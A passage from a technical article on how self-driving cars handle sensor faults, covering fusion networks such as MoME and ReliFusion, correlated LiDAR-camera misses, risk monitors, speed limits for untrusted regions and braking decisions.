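Yu and colleagues attribute this to how the networks combine the data. Many of them use the LiDAR data to select locations and then attach image features to those locations, so if the LiDAR returns nothing, the network has nowhere to attach them. The same thing happens on a small scale when the LiDAR misses a single object. When the researchers deleted all the LiDAR points on about half the objects, TransFusion's score fell to 34.6, even though those objects were still visible in the images.

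One proposed minimum standard for fusion is that a system that loses one sensor should never perform worse than a network built for the other sensor alone. A system can meet this standard by running a separate detector for each sensor and merging the lists of detected objects at the end, but engineers then have several modules to maintain, and training them together is hard.

### MoME: choosing the sensor for each object

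*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) describes MoME, a single detector network that keeps the sensors separable. MoME starts with a fixed set of object queries. Each query is a set of numbers tied to a point in the scene, and the network refines it into a detected object or rejects it.

1. One part of the network converts the LiDAR scan into an overhead grid of features, and another converts the camera images into image features.
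2. Three decoders can turn a query into a detection. One uses only camera features, one uses only LiDAR features, and one uses both.
3. A router chooses a decoder for each query. It projects the query's point onto the LiDAR grid and the camera image and examines a small window around it in each, 5 cells wide in the grid and 15 in the image features.
4. The router calculates a probability for each decoder and sends the query to the most probable one.

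Park and colleagues first trained the decoders on intact data, then froze them and trained the router. During router training, they removed all the LiDAR data in a third of cases, all the camera data in another third and nothing in the rest. This made the correct choice obvious, such as the camera decoder when the LiDAR data were missing. The training included no partial faults, but the router can still respond to them because its choice is based on a small window around each query.

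They compared MoME with CMT, an earlier fusion network whose training also included missing sensors. The scores are mAP on nuScenes-R.

| Condition | CMT | MoME | MoME's loss from intact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact data | 70.3 | 71.2 | – |
| No LiDAR | 38.3 | 42.5 | 28.7 |
| No cameras | 61.7 | 63.6 | 7.6 |
| LiDAR covers only the front 120° | 43.9 | 50.6 | 20.6 |
| No LiDAR points on about half the objects | 66.7 | 67.0 | 4.2 |
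| Mud on the camera lenses | 65.0 | 65.6 | 5.6 |

MoME scored 4.2 points higher than CMT without LiDAR, 1.9 higher without cameras and 6.7 higher with the limited LiDAR view. It also beat the single-sensor networks in the 2023 benchmark, so it meets Yu and colleagues' standard against them. But it lost 40% of its score without LiDAR. The faults most like a flagged region were missing points on single objects and mud on a lens, and with those faults MoME beat CMT by only 0.3 and 0.6 points. Another network, SparseFusion, scored 67.2 with muddy lenses, higher than both.

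The router's assignments help explain this pattern. With intact data, it sent 94% of queries to the decoder that uses both sensors and 6% to the camera decoder. The camera decoder's share rose to 92% without LiDAR and 62% with the limited LiDAR view, but only to 10% when half the objects had no LiDAR points. Most queries probably do not correspond to an object, so these shares may hide some switching among the queries that do. Even so, the router seems to respond much more strongly to a large empty sector than to a few missing points.

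With the small windows, MoME kept an average of 80.5% of its intact score across the failures. When the router used the whole scene, MoME kept only 74.1%, less than CMT's 78.4%. Park and colleagues also ran all three decoders and kept the most confident result, which cut the score on intact data to 33.4. The decoders' confidence scales were not comparable, so this method could choose an overconfident decoder's detection over a better one. A planner that picks the sensor with the highest reported confidence could fail in the same way.

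MoME took 274 ms to process a frame and CMT took 270 ms, so the router adds only about 4 ms. However, the car in the running example has only 0.27 s before it must brake, and MoME takes about that long to process one frame. A production system would need a faster version or would have to start slowing before the result arrived.

A fault flag could control the router directly, so that every query in the flagged region goes to a decoder that doesn't use the flagged sensor. This would help with ghost objects in particular, because the router learned to react to missing data, and a reflection instead adds points that look normal. Park and colleagues did not test false points or an external flag.

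### ReliFusion: one reliability score for each sensor

*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) presents ReliFusion, which gives the LiDAR and the cameras each a reliability score between 0 and 1. During training, the network learns to produce similar descriptions for an intact LiDAR scan and its matching images, and dissimilar ones when either is corrupted. It calculates the reliability scores from these descriptions and multiplies each sensor's contribution by its score. It also combines camera features from several moments.

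ReliFusion's mAP was 70.6 with intact data, 52.4 when the LiDAR covered only the front 180°, 44.9 when it covered only the front 120°, and 24.6 with no LiDAR. BEVFusion, the strongest earlier network in that comparison, scored 67.9, 46.4, 41.5 and 12.4 under the same conditions. ReliFusion did better in every case, but without LiDAR it scored well below the camera-only DETR3D's 34.9, so it does not meet Yu and colleagues' standard.

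These scores can't be compared with MoME's because the two papers report very different results for what should be the same baseline. With the front 120° of LiDAR, BEVFusion scored 41.5 in Sadeghian and colleagues' paper and about 21 in Park and colleagues'.

Most of ReliFusion's improvement came from combining views and moments. With the front 120° of LiDAR, a version without the new modules scored 25.4, and combining views and moments raised this to 36.6. A new way of merging the two sensors then raised it to 40.3, and the reliability scores raised it to 44.9. However, each reliability score applies to a whole sensor, so handling a local fault still requires weights that vary from cell to cell, like VG-SAF's.

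### Stored street images as an extra source

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) extends existing driving networks with stored street-level images, which supply what the cameras cannot show. The images were taken earlier, so mud or fog during the drive does not affect them. Before the drive, software collects images from Google Street View every 5 m along each lane and stores a compact numerical description of each. The descriptions for about 6.5 km² take up 939 MB. During the drive, the system finds the car's lane, follows the planned route and retrieves 20 descriptions covering the next 100 m or so.

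The driving network then combines these descriptions with its live camera data. A learned gate controls how strongly the stored images affect the result. The network can also fall back on a set of fixed values when the stored images do not fit the scene.

Yeon and colleagues added PriorEye to a network called GTRS-Dense and overlaid five kinds of dirt and damage on the camera images. They scored the driving out of 100 on collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, progress and comfort.

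| Camera condition | Without stored images | With stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Heavy mud cut the score by 53.2% without PriorEye's stored images and by 32.5% with them. Across all five conditions, including fingerprints and handprints, PriorEye reduced the average drop from 20.6% to 13.9%, but the relative drop under frost stayed almost the same. PriorEye took 9.3 ms per frame.

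Stored images can be wrong, for example after roadworks. When the researchers replaced them with images from 500 m away, the score fell from 48.6 to 45.3, which was still slightly above the result without PriorEye. Without the fallback values, the score fell to 38.5. The system retrieves images by the car's location alone, so a sensor fault that disturbs localisation could also make it retrieve the wrong images.

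A stored image can show that there is a stop sign or a crossing behind the mud, which gives the car a reason to slow down. In one example, the network averaged 18.2 km/h instead of 24.2 km/h as it approached a crossing it could not yet detect. But the image does not show who is on the crossing now or what colour the traffic light is, so it can make the car more cautious about a flagged region but never show that the region is free.

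### When both sensors miss the same object

Relying on the remaining sensors works best if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of objects. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each sensor's misses has a cause that affects both. If p is the miss rate of each sensor,

P(both miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

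With β = 0.1, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. Joint misses are 11 times as common as they would be if the sensors missed independently, and almost all of them come from the shared cause. Separating the causes would help much more than adding a third sensor with the same miss rate and the same shared cause, which would reduce the rate only to 0.10%.

The conditional probability matters more for a car that has already lost one sensor. If the first sensor has missed an object, the chance that the second has missed it too is 0.108% / 1%, or 10.8%. If the two sensors' misses were independent, it would be 1%.

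Weather can create this dependence even if the sensors fail independently in any given conditions. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 5% of driving and each of two sensors misses 10% of objects in it. If each sensor misses 1% of objects overall, it must miss about 0.53% in dry weather. Both sensors then miss the same object about 0.05% of the time overall, five times the rate expected if their misses were independent across all weather, and 1% of the time in the rain. An average over all weather therefore understates the rate of joint misses in the conditions where a fault flag is most likely.

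Research on sensor faults includes many examples of causes that affect more than one sensor. Park and colleagues note that rain significantly affects both LiDAR and cameras. Yu and colleagues show a rainy-day scan in which a black car returned almost no LiDAR points while the white car next to it looked normal. A dark car on a wet day may also be hard to see in a camera image. Snow, fog and sandstorms affect several sensors at once, and a single splash can cover neighbouring ones.

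Other shared causes are inside the car. Yu and colleagues list faults in the onboard computer, the clock that synchronises the sensors, and the data connections. In rare cases, one sensor's data can stay frozen for over a minute, so the fusion software compares a live image with an old scan. Rough roads can shake sensors out of alignment. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes automatic cleaning and heating that keep the sensors clear, which removes one shared cause. But if several sensors share a pump or a power supply, its failure could affect them all.

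The effect on the running example depends on how the system produced the flag. The flag gives a 49% chance that the cluster is spurious, and so a 51% chance that it is real. Suppose the camera and radar each miss 1% of real objects and never report an object on an empty road. The table shows the chance that the cluster is real when neither sensor detects anything there.

| Source of the flag | Independent misses | A tenth of misses shared |
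|---|---|---|
| A check that did not use the camera or radar | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| A mismatch between the LiDAR and the camera | 1.0% | 10% |

In the second row, the flag is already based partly on the camera's view of a clear road, so only the radar adds new evidence. If the cluster is real, the camera must have missed it, which makes it more likely that the radar missed it too. Counting the camera twice would make a 10% risk look like 0.11%. The flag should therefore record which sensors contributed to it.

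The published scores are little help in estimating β. Yu and colleagues tested only one failure at a time, and MoME's router was trained on cases in which at least one sensor was intact. In fog and rain, the router sent 99% of queries to the decoder that uses both sensors, since it cannot reject both. MoME's mAP in the rainy nuScenes recordings was 72.2, slightly higher than its overall score, so those recordings probably contain little rain heavy enough to affect detection. Engineers would have to count joint misses by weather and location. They would also need a separate record of which objects were present, because an object that every sensor missed does not appear in the car's own records.

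A planner can use the fault type to account for causes that could affect several sensors. If the flag indicates mud on one sensor's window, the planner can trust the other sensors as usual. If it indicates rain or fog, the planner should trust the others less too, even if their own checks have found no fault. Data from a nearby vehicle may not help then, because that vehicle is driving through the same weather.

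### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines them with LiDAR and radar. In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that the extra sensors make a car less safe because they can contradict the cameras. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked, according to Teslarati. At a conference in January 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, also dismissed the need for sensors such as LiDAR, according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim*.

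Musk's question is partly justified. A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, and the fusion networks in the 2023 benchmark did worse without LiDAR than a network that had never used it. MoME suggests that the second problem comes largely from how engineers design and train the network. Removing the LiDAR ends the disagreement, but it leaves any camera error in place and removes one way of detecting it. A fault flag based on separate evidence, such as visible dirt on a sensor, can often show which sensor to trust in the affected region.

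Waymo's Dolgov argued the opposite in a talk in August 2026. He said that cameras might be enough to match human drivers, but that with weak sensing the improvement in safety "flattens out way too early" (CleanTechnica, *Waymo CEO*, 2026). Electrek (2026) reports him saying that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", because the system always fuses them into a single view. But he also said that having several types protects against physical problems, such as a leaf or branch blocking a camera, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. The two statements are compatible, but only the second describes a fallback, which depends on the fused system still working when one input is blocked.

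Waymo (2026) cites more than 200 million miles of driving as proof that full autonomy at scale needs more than cameras. That record shows that a car with all three sensor types can operate without a driver, but not how the same car would perform without LiDAR. Musk said that Tesla's safety improved after it concentrated on cameras, but that comparison would have to separate the effect of changing sensors from the effect of software improvements.

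The two designs have different fallbacks for a flagged region. If mud covers part of one camera on a camera-only car, another camera with an overlapping view can take over. Low sun can dazzle every camera that faces it, whereas LiDAR and radar keep working because they emit their own light or radio waves. Tesla has also reduced the variety of its close-range sensors. Electrek (2022) reported that it was replacing its ultrasonic parking sensors with a network that estimates occupied space from camera images, and that the change would limit some features.

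In a request to Tesla for information about poor visibility, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common. When one of them degrades all the cameras facing the road ahead, a camera-only car has no other type of sensor to fall back on, so it has to slow down, stop or alert the driver.

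## Setting speed and path around an untrusted region

When no trusted sensor covers a flagged region, the planner must first work out whether the fault matters to the car's current path and speed. Many flagged regions lie where their contents could not affect the car, such as on the far pavement or behind a barrier, and a car that slowed for every fault flag would make little progress. If the fault does matter, the planner must choose a safe speed and decide which manoeuvres to give up for now.

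### Checking whether the fault matters

Better information about a scene rarely changes what the car does. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran an object detector on 3,376 camera frames at low and high resolution, then passed both sets of detections to the same braking controller. They scored each decision for braking too little, braking needlessly and changing commands. The higher resolution changed the score in only 273 frames, about 8%.

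Some of those changes were for the worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus only at high resolution, but the software wrongly placed it in the car's path and braked hard for no reason. Across the datasets and planners that Cong and Luong tested, 34% to 62% of the changes that affected the score made it worse. They varied image resolution rather than simulating sensor faults, and they scored one decision at a time. Still, their results are a reason to check what a correction would change before acting on it.

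Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a method for this check:

1. A fault monitor, such as the diagnostic graph described earlier, identifies what has gone wrong.
2. The software builds plausible alternative scenes. If the camera missed a car that the radar detected, the alternative scenes contain a car where the radar located it.
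3. A prediction network generates many possible futures for the perceived scene and for the alternatives, with the self-driving car following its current plan in all of them. Each future receives a cost, which is higher when other road users come dangerously close.
4. If the alternatives are much riskier than the perceived scene, the software raises an alarm.

The measure it uses is relative scenario risk. Let A be the cost of a future in the perceived scene, B the cost of a future in an alternative scene, and θ the highest acceptable cost. Then

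relative scenario risk = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ).

This is the probability that the alternative is too risky, given that the perceived scene looks acceptable. The software sets the threshold θ so that a fraction p of the futures in the perceived scene have a cost of at most θ. A scene that is already dangerous therefore gets a higher threshold. For example, if the sensors correctly detect a car cutting in, an error in a distant cyclist's speed adds little risk and should not raise an alarm.

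The software samples the two sets of futures separately, so it does not know how A and B depend on each other. It uses the lowest risk that any dependence would allow. Ignoring sampling error, this is

lower bound = 1 − P(B ≤ θ)/p, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose p is 0.99. If 5% of the alternative futures stay within the threshold, the lower bound is 0.95, which exceeds the alarm level of 0.9 used in the experiments. If 70% stay within it, the bound is 0.29 and there is no alarm.

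Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated scenarios built from NuPlan, a collection of driving recordings. The faults they introduced were missed obstacles, ghost objects, wrong speeds or sizes, misread traffic lights and errors in the car's own position. They counted a scenario as high-risk if the car crashed, which happened in 24. The table compares the method with two others. One raises an alarm when the predicted probability of a collision is high, and the other assumes that all vehicles might steer towards a collision. The counts for these two are calculated from their reported accuracy and detection rates.

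| Method | Crashes detected, of 24 | False alarms, of 76 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk | 22 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Worst-case movement | 23 | 71 | 0.39 |

Relative scenario risk achieved twice the best competing F1 score, which combines missed crashes and false alarms. Almost all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The first alarm came 4.72 s before the crash on average (median 3.03 s). At 50 km/h, the car in the running example needs at least 1.9 s of warning to stop before reaching an obstacle. The calculation took 0.29 s on average on a desktop computer, and most of that time went to predicting the futures. That is slightly longer than the 0.27 s the example car has before it must brake.

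Generating the alternative scenes was much easier in the test than it would be on the road. The test took the true positions and speeds of all objects and added a little random noise, typically 0.2 m in position. The estimator therefore had almost exact information about what the sensors had got wrong, whereas a fault flag is usually consistent with several possible errors.

The alarm level would also need to change when the flag is uncertain. In the running example, the cluster has a 51% chance of being real. If the car treats the road as clear, about 51% of the alternative futures contain an obstacle in its path, so the relative scenario risk is about 0.51. With an alarm level of 0.9, the software would raise no alarm despite a roughly even chance of a crash. It should estimate the risk for each possibility separately, then weight each result by how likely that possibility is and how bad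 its consequences would be. The method also raises no alarm about needless braking for a ghost object, because removing the object from the perceived scene makes the alternative safer.

The proven error bound is also limited, because with 1,000 samples it doesn't cover p = 0.99, the best-scoring setting. At 90% confidence, the bound includes an allowance of 0.039 for sampling error. Adding this to 0.99 gives a fraction above 1, for which no threshold exists. Covering that setting would take about 15,000 samples.

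Antonante and colleagues left to future work a complete monitor, with alternative scenes generated from real sensor data and tested in closed loop. *EMPERROR* (2024) replaces independent noise on each object with a model that imitates a real detector's errors across a whole scene, including false detections. Its tests on three camera-based detectors showed that plausible but rare errors can mislead a learned planner. Such a model could supply the monitor with more realistic alternative scenes.

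### Choosing a speed for the trusted distance

If the fault matters, the planner can treat the flagged region as a blind corner and assume that a road user may be in it or about to emerge. The car then has to be able to stop within the trusted free space in front of the region. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at,

where d is the trusted distance, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, use this formula as a speed limit that changes as the car moves. The table uses the running example's reaction time of 0.5 s, with its deceleration of 5 m/s² and a lower value for a slippery road.

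| Trusted distance | Highest speed at 5 m/s² | Highest speed at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 18 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 20 m | 43 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 57 km/h |

The trusted distance runs from the front bumper to the near edge of the flagged region, including the region's margin. Halving it from 20 m to 10 m lowers the car's speed limit by about a third. If the cluster could be at 25 m instead of 30 m because of a range error, the limit falls from 54 to 49 km/h.

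The formula holds only if whatever is in the region stays still or moves away. On a narrow road where a vehicle might come towards the car, both have to be able to stop within the trusted distance. Two cars with the running example's brakes, each travelling at 50 km/h, would need 52 m between them.

Rules for automated driving already link speed to sensing. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without driver input, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must set its maximum operating speed according to the environment and the current capability of its sensors, and continuously check how far ahead it can reliably detect objects. The clause on forward vision, reproduced in Law Insider's *Forward detection range Sample Clauses*, requires a detection range of at least 46 m for a maximum speed of 60 km/h. With the running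 example's values, the stopping distance at that speed is 36 m, about 10 m less than the required range.

According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), American road design guidance assumes that human drivers react in 2.5 s and brake at 3.4 m/s², which gives a sight distance of 85 m at 60 km/h. An automated car can justify a shorter distance only if it reacts faster and brakes harder. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) argues that the car should monitor its detection range, sensor failures and the grip of the road, and slow down when any of them worsens.

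A car following another vehicle can increase the gap as well as slow down. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), the required gap depends on both vehicles' speeds and braking abilities, plus a margin for poor visibility. If the following car holds its speed v while it reacts, the formula becomes

gap = v·t + v²/(2a) − v_L²/(2a_L) + margin,

where v_L and a_L are the speed and deceleration of the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 50 km/h and the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the gap is 14.2 m plus the margin. The margin grows slowly with a moderate loss of visibility and approaches its maximum when the loss is severe. However, it depends on a single measure of forward visibility, so a small flagged region in the lane might hardly change it. A planner that knows where the region is should also apply the limit for the trusted distance.

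### Passing a region beside the lane

A flagged region beside the car's path needs a different calculation, because someone emerging from it takes time to reach the path. Graubohm and colleagues apply their speed limit only while a hidden pedestrian could still step in front of the car, because slowing down no longer helps once the car is close enough to pass first.

Suppose the region is a distance y to the side of the car's path and a person leaves it at speed w. They reach the path after y/w seconds. A car holding a steady speed can always either stop or pass first if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it travels in that time. This gives

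v ≤ 2a(y/w − t).

The table uses the running example's braking values and rounds the results down. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is the one Graubohm and colleagues use. They also note that even young children can run at about 10 km/h (2.8 m/s).

| Sideways gap | Person walking out | Child running out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 km/h | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 27 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 3 m | 49 km/h | 20 km/h |

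A running child 1 m from the car's path reaches it in 0.36 s, before the brakes take hold. Each extra metre makes a large difference, so moving sideways can be more effective than slowing down. The planner should shift the path away from the flagged region if the other side of the lane is clear, then reduce speed for the gap that remains. The formula covers only people who step in front of the car, not those who run into its side, which can happen even when the car is standing still.

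A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how much the assumed speed matters. A Waymo car without a passenger struck a nine-year-old who was crossing between junctions in a school zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before impact. Waymo estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

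The accounts describe a blocked view, not a sensor fault, but a flagged region beside a parked car would pose the same problem. By the calculation above, 27 km/h is slow enough for a person who walks out 2 m from the car's path, but more than three times too fast for a running child. The car was in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, which was good reason to allow for someone running. A planner could set the assumed pedestrian speed from such cues instead of using one value for the whole city.

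### Planning before the view closes

A car can enforce speed limits like these with a safety filter, software that checks each planned movement and brakes if the plan becomes unsafe. If the planner does not allow for the filter, the car may brake late and hard. Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of a planner in a simulation where a car approaches the crest of a hill at 14 m/s (50 km/h). The car's view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m, and a stationary vehicle may be just beyond the crest.

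The version that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time. Adding a safety filter prevented the crash, but the filter did not act for the first two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a vehicle beyond the crest. If the road was clear, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third version planned for the hidden area from the start, so it slowed down early, never triggered the filter and could still stop for the stationary vehicle.

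The third version works by building a tree of possible speed profiles, and it makes a new plan every 0.2 s:

1. It generates many ways to accelerate, hold speed or brake over the next few seconds.
2. It keeps a profile only if the car avoids all visible vehicles along their predicted paths, assuming that nothing emerges from the hidden area.
3. It also requires an escape. At the end of each stage, the car must be able to brake to a stop without hitting anything that could have emerged by then.
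4. It chooses the surviving profile with the smoothest ride and the speed closest to the target. If none survives, the car carries out the escape from the previous plan.

The car therefore drives for the likely case while keeping an emergency manoeuvre available for the worst case. Calculations for the hidden area use a reachable set, as described earlier for predictions. The earlier paper *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* already included the safety check and recommended a planner that slows sooner, so that the car rarely needs its emergency manoeuvre.

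A fault flag may arrive without warning, so it is harder to plan for than a hill crest, which a map can show in advance. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, but if the LiDAR was already missing an obstacle in the cycle before the flag, the escape plan calculated then may lead into it. They suggest shrinking the visible area slightly to allow for perception errors. A planner could also keep the stopping distance shorter than the trusted distance, so that the car can still stop if part of that distance becomes untrusted.

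Once a flag is active, the same planner can handle a persistent fault such as mud. The hidden directions are known, and the planner can calculate how the hidden area will move with the car. *Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (2018) found that its planner drove more slowly when the simulated sensor range was shorter, and likened this to driving after partial sensor failure. The test changed only the range and did not include a sensor that reports false data within that range.

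### How cautious the assumptions should be

Assuming the worst about every hidden place can bring traffic almost to a halt. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, warned that this leads to "over defensive, non natural driving". It proposes planning for the worst case within reasonable assumptions about other road users, such as a limit on how hard they will brake.

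Graubohm and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation of a narrow street with three large recreational vehicles parked along it. Oncoming traffic left the car only 0.325 m between it and the parked vehicles, and the speed limit was 30 km/h. Their moderate assumptions were a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 1 s and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². Their extreme assumptions combined a very slow reaction, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

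| Assumptions | Lowest speed limit | Average speed past the vehicles | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for hidden people | None below the posted limit | 30 km/h | 16.8 s |
| Moderate | 1.7 km/h | 10.3 km/h | 29.1 s |
| Extreme | 0.02 km/h | 1.9 km/h | 76.0 s |

Even the moderate assumptions slowed the car to less than walking pace at each vehicle and required uncomfortable braking. Some danger also remained, because a child might run or the road might be icy. Reasonable assumptions therefore make caution less disruptive, but they don't remove the conflict between safety and practical speed. The same conflict arises under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that meeting one of its conditions for not blaming the car would require speeds below 10 km/h near some hidden areas.

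Better sensors and planning can avoid part of the delay. The street in this test was especially hard, since a roof sensor could see over lower cars and rule out a hidden person sooner. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) imagine phantom vehicles in the hidden area, calculate where they could go and use the result to set speed limits. Their planner then optimises two paths together, one that moves forward to get a better view and one that keeps the car safe if a vehicle appears. This improved both safety and travel time at simulated and real junctions with blocked views. The method helps less with mud on a lens, because the mud moves with the car.

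Better planning cannot protect a person who steps out within the car's stopping distance. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone how much of this risk is acceptable, and that the choice needs public debate. Cities could also remove some hidden areas, for instance by changing where vehicles park.

Slowing for a fault flag delays a car less than slowing for parked cars, provided that flags are rare and brief. A car that slows for 0.3 s because of a reflection loses almost no time. If a lens stays dirty for the whole trip, the car must slow at every junction, and stopping to clean the lens may be better than continuing slowly.

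### Manoeuvres to withhold

Slowing down does not make every manoeuvre safe. In a simulation for *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024), a car waited for an oncoming vehicle to pass, then pulled out to overtake a stopped vehicle and hit a second oncoming vehicle that had been out of view. When the planner accounted for hidden vehicles, the car reached its destination. While a region is flagged, the planner should rule out manoeuvres that depend on it and keep the others available.

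| Flagged region | Manoeuvres to withhold | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in the car's lane | Overtaking and driving faster than the trusted distance allows | Slow down or follow at a longer distance |
| Oncoming lane | Overtaking and turning across traffic | Stay in its lane |
| Beside the car | Lane changes and turns towards that side | Continue ahead or move to the other side |
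| Behind the car | Reversing and moving into a faster lane | Drive forwards in its lane |
| Side road at a junction | Entering without right of way | Wait, or creep forward if that improves the view |
| Traffic light | Crossing as if the light were green | Prepare to stop at the line |
| Ground close to the car | Moving off from a standstill | Remain stopped until another sensor shows the ground is clear |

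The amount of trusted space needed depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose a vehicle in the next lane is approaching from behind 50 km/h faster than the self-driving car. If its driver takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 46 m before the speeds match, so a self-driving car with only 30 m of trusted view behind it should not pull out. The UN regulation defines the area to consider for a lane change as extending ahead of and behind the car and across to the far side of the lane beyond the target lane. A planner can compare that area with the flagged region and reject the lane change if the two overlap and no other sensor covers the overlap.

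Overtaking on a country road can require a car to see farther than its sensors can, even when they have no faults. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) puts the required detection range for oncoming vehicles at up to 900 m, compared with about 250 m for current car sensors.

A car also needs trusted space to swerve around a flagged region. In the running example, the region is 2.8 m wide including its margin and the lane is 3.5 m wide. That leaves at most 0.7 m of the lane, so a car 1.9 m wide would have to move at least 1.2 m into the next lane to pass. If the planner has no trusted sensor data for that lane, braking in the current lane is safer.

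### Deciding what to do about the cluster

In the running example, the flag leaves a 51% chance that the cluster at 30 m is a real object. Suppose the camera did not contribute to the flag and now shows a clear road. It misses 2% of real objects and reports an object in 2% of empty places. The chance that the cluster is real becomes

0.51 × 0.02 / (0.51 × 0.02 + 0.49 × 0.98) = 2.1%.

A 2% risk may look small enough to ignore, but the decision also depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the chance that the object is real, C the cost of hitting it and B the cost of braking for nothing. Ignoring the cluster has the lower expected cost only if

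p·C < (1 − p)·B, or C/B < (1 − p)/p = 47.

The car should therefore ignore the cluster only if a collision is less than about 47 times as bad as needless braking. A crash at 50 km/h is far more than 47 times as bad as a brief jolt for the passengers, so the car should brake.

Traffic behind the car can change this result. If needless hard braking had a 1 in 20 chance of causing an equally serious rear-end crash, C/B would be only 20, and ignoring the cluster would do less expected harm than braking hard. The planner therefore needs the distance to the following vehicle. It can also brake gently instead of braking hard or ignoring the cluster.

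More evidence would also help. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the chance that the cluster is real has to fall below 0.1% before the car can ignore it. Suppose the radar also shows nothing, misses 5% of real objects and gives false reports in 5% of empty places. If its errors are independent of the camera's, the odds against a real object rise from 47 to 1 to about 890 to 1, just short of the roughly 1,000 to 1 required. If heavy rain makes the radar miss 30% of the objects that the camera has missed, the odds rise only to about 150 to 1.

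Gentle braking gives the car more time to collect this evidence. It can start to slow down as soon as the flag arrives, then either brake hard or release the brakes. If g is the gentle deceleration and T the time from the flag to the order to brake hard, the car can stop within the distance D to the cluster if

v·t + v·T − ½gT² + (v − gT)²/(2a) ≤ D.

The first term is the distance travelled before the gentle braking takes effect. The next two terms cover the gentle braking, and the last covers the hard braking. The table uses an assumed delay of 0.5 s before each change in braking takes effect.

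| Gentle deceleration | Time to decide | Complete LiDAR sweeps | Speed lost if the cluster is a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 s | 2 | 0 km/h |
| 1 m/s² | 0.34 s | 3 | 1 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 0.47 s | 4 | 3 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 0.74 s | 7 | 8 km/h |

Braking at 2 m/s² gives the car time for two more LiDAR sweeps and one run of the 0.29 s risk calculation. If the cluster turns out to be a ghost, the car has lost about 3 km/h. The car moves closer as it brakes, so its sensors may capture more detail and its laser pulses strike any reflecting glass at a different angle. More frames from a camera dazzled by low sun would add little information.

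If the new evidence reduces the risk enough, the car releases the brakes. If doubt remains after 0.47 s, it has to brake at 5 m/s² to stop before the cluster. Braking early gains much more time when the flag arrives sooner. For a cluster 50 m away, gentle braking at 2 m/s² extends the time it has to decide from 1.7 s to 4.0 s.

### Choosing among the fallbacks

A planner can combine all three fallbacks. In the running example, it gives the cluster less weight, keeps using its earlier information about the lane, and checks the camera and radar while it slows down. The table lists what each fallback contributes and where it fails.

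| Fallback | Best use | Characteristic failure | Time limit | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out or down-weight the flagged data | Data with little useful information, such as pixels covered by mud, or a suspected ghost | The software treats the gap as clear road or discards a real object | None, if the region stays unknown while the flag is active | The car slows until it can stop within the trusted free space |
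| Carry earlier predictions forward | Objects that the car tracked well before the fault began | The prediction misses a new object or a sudden change of speed | Usually under 1 s, counted from the last trusted data | The car can briefly keep its path, then has to slow down |
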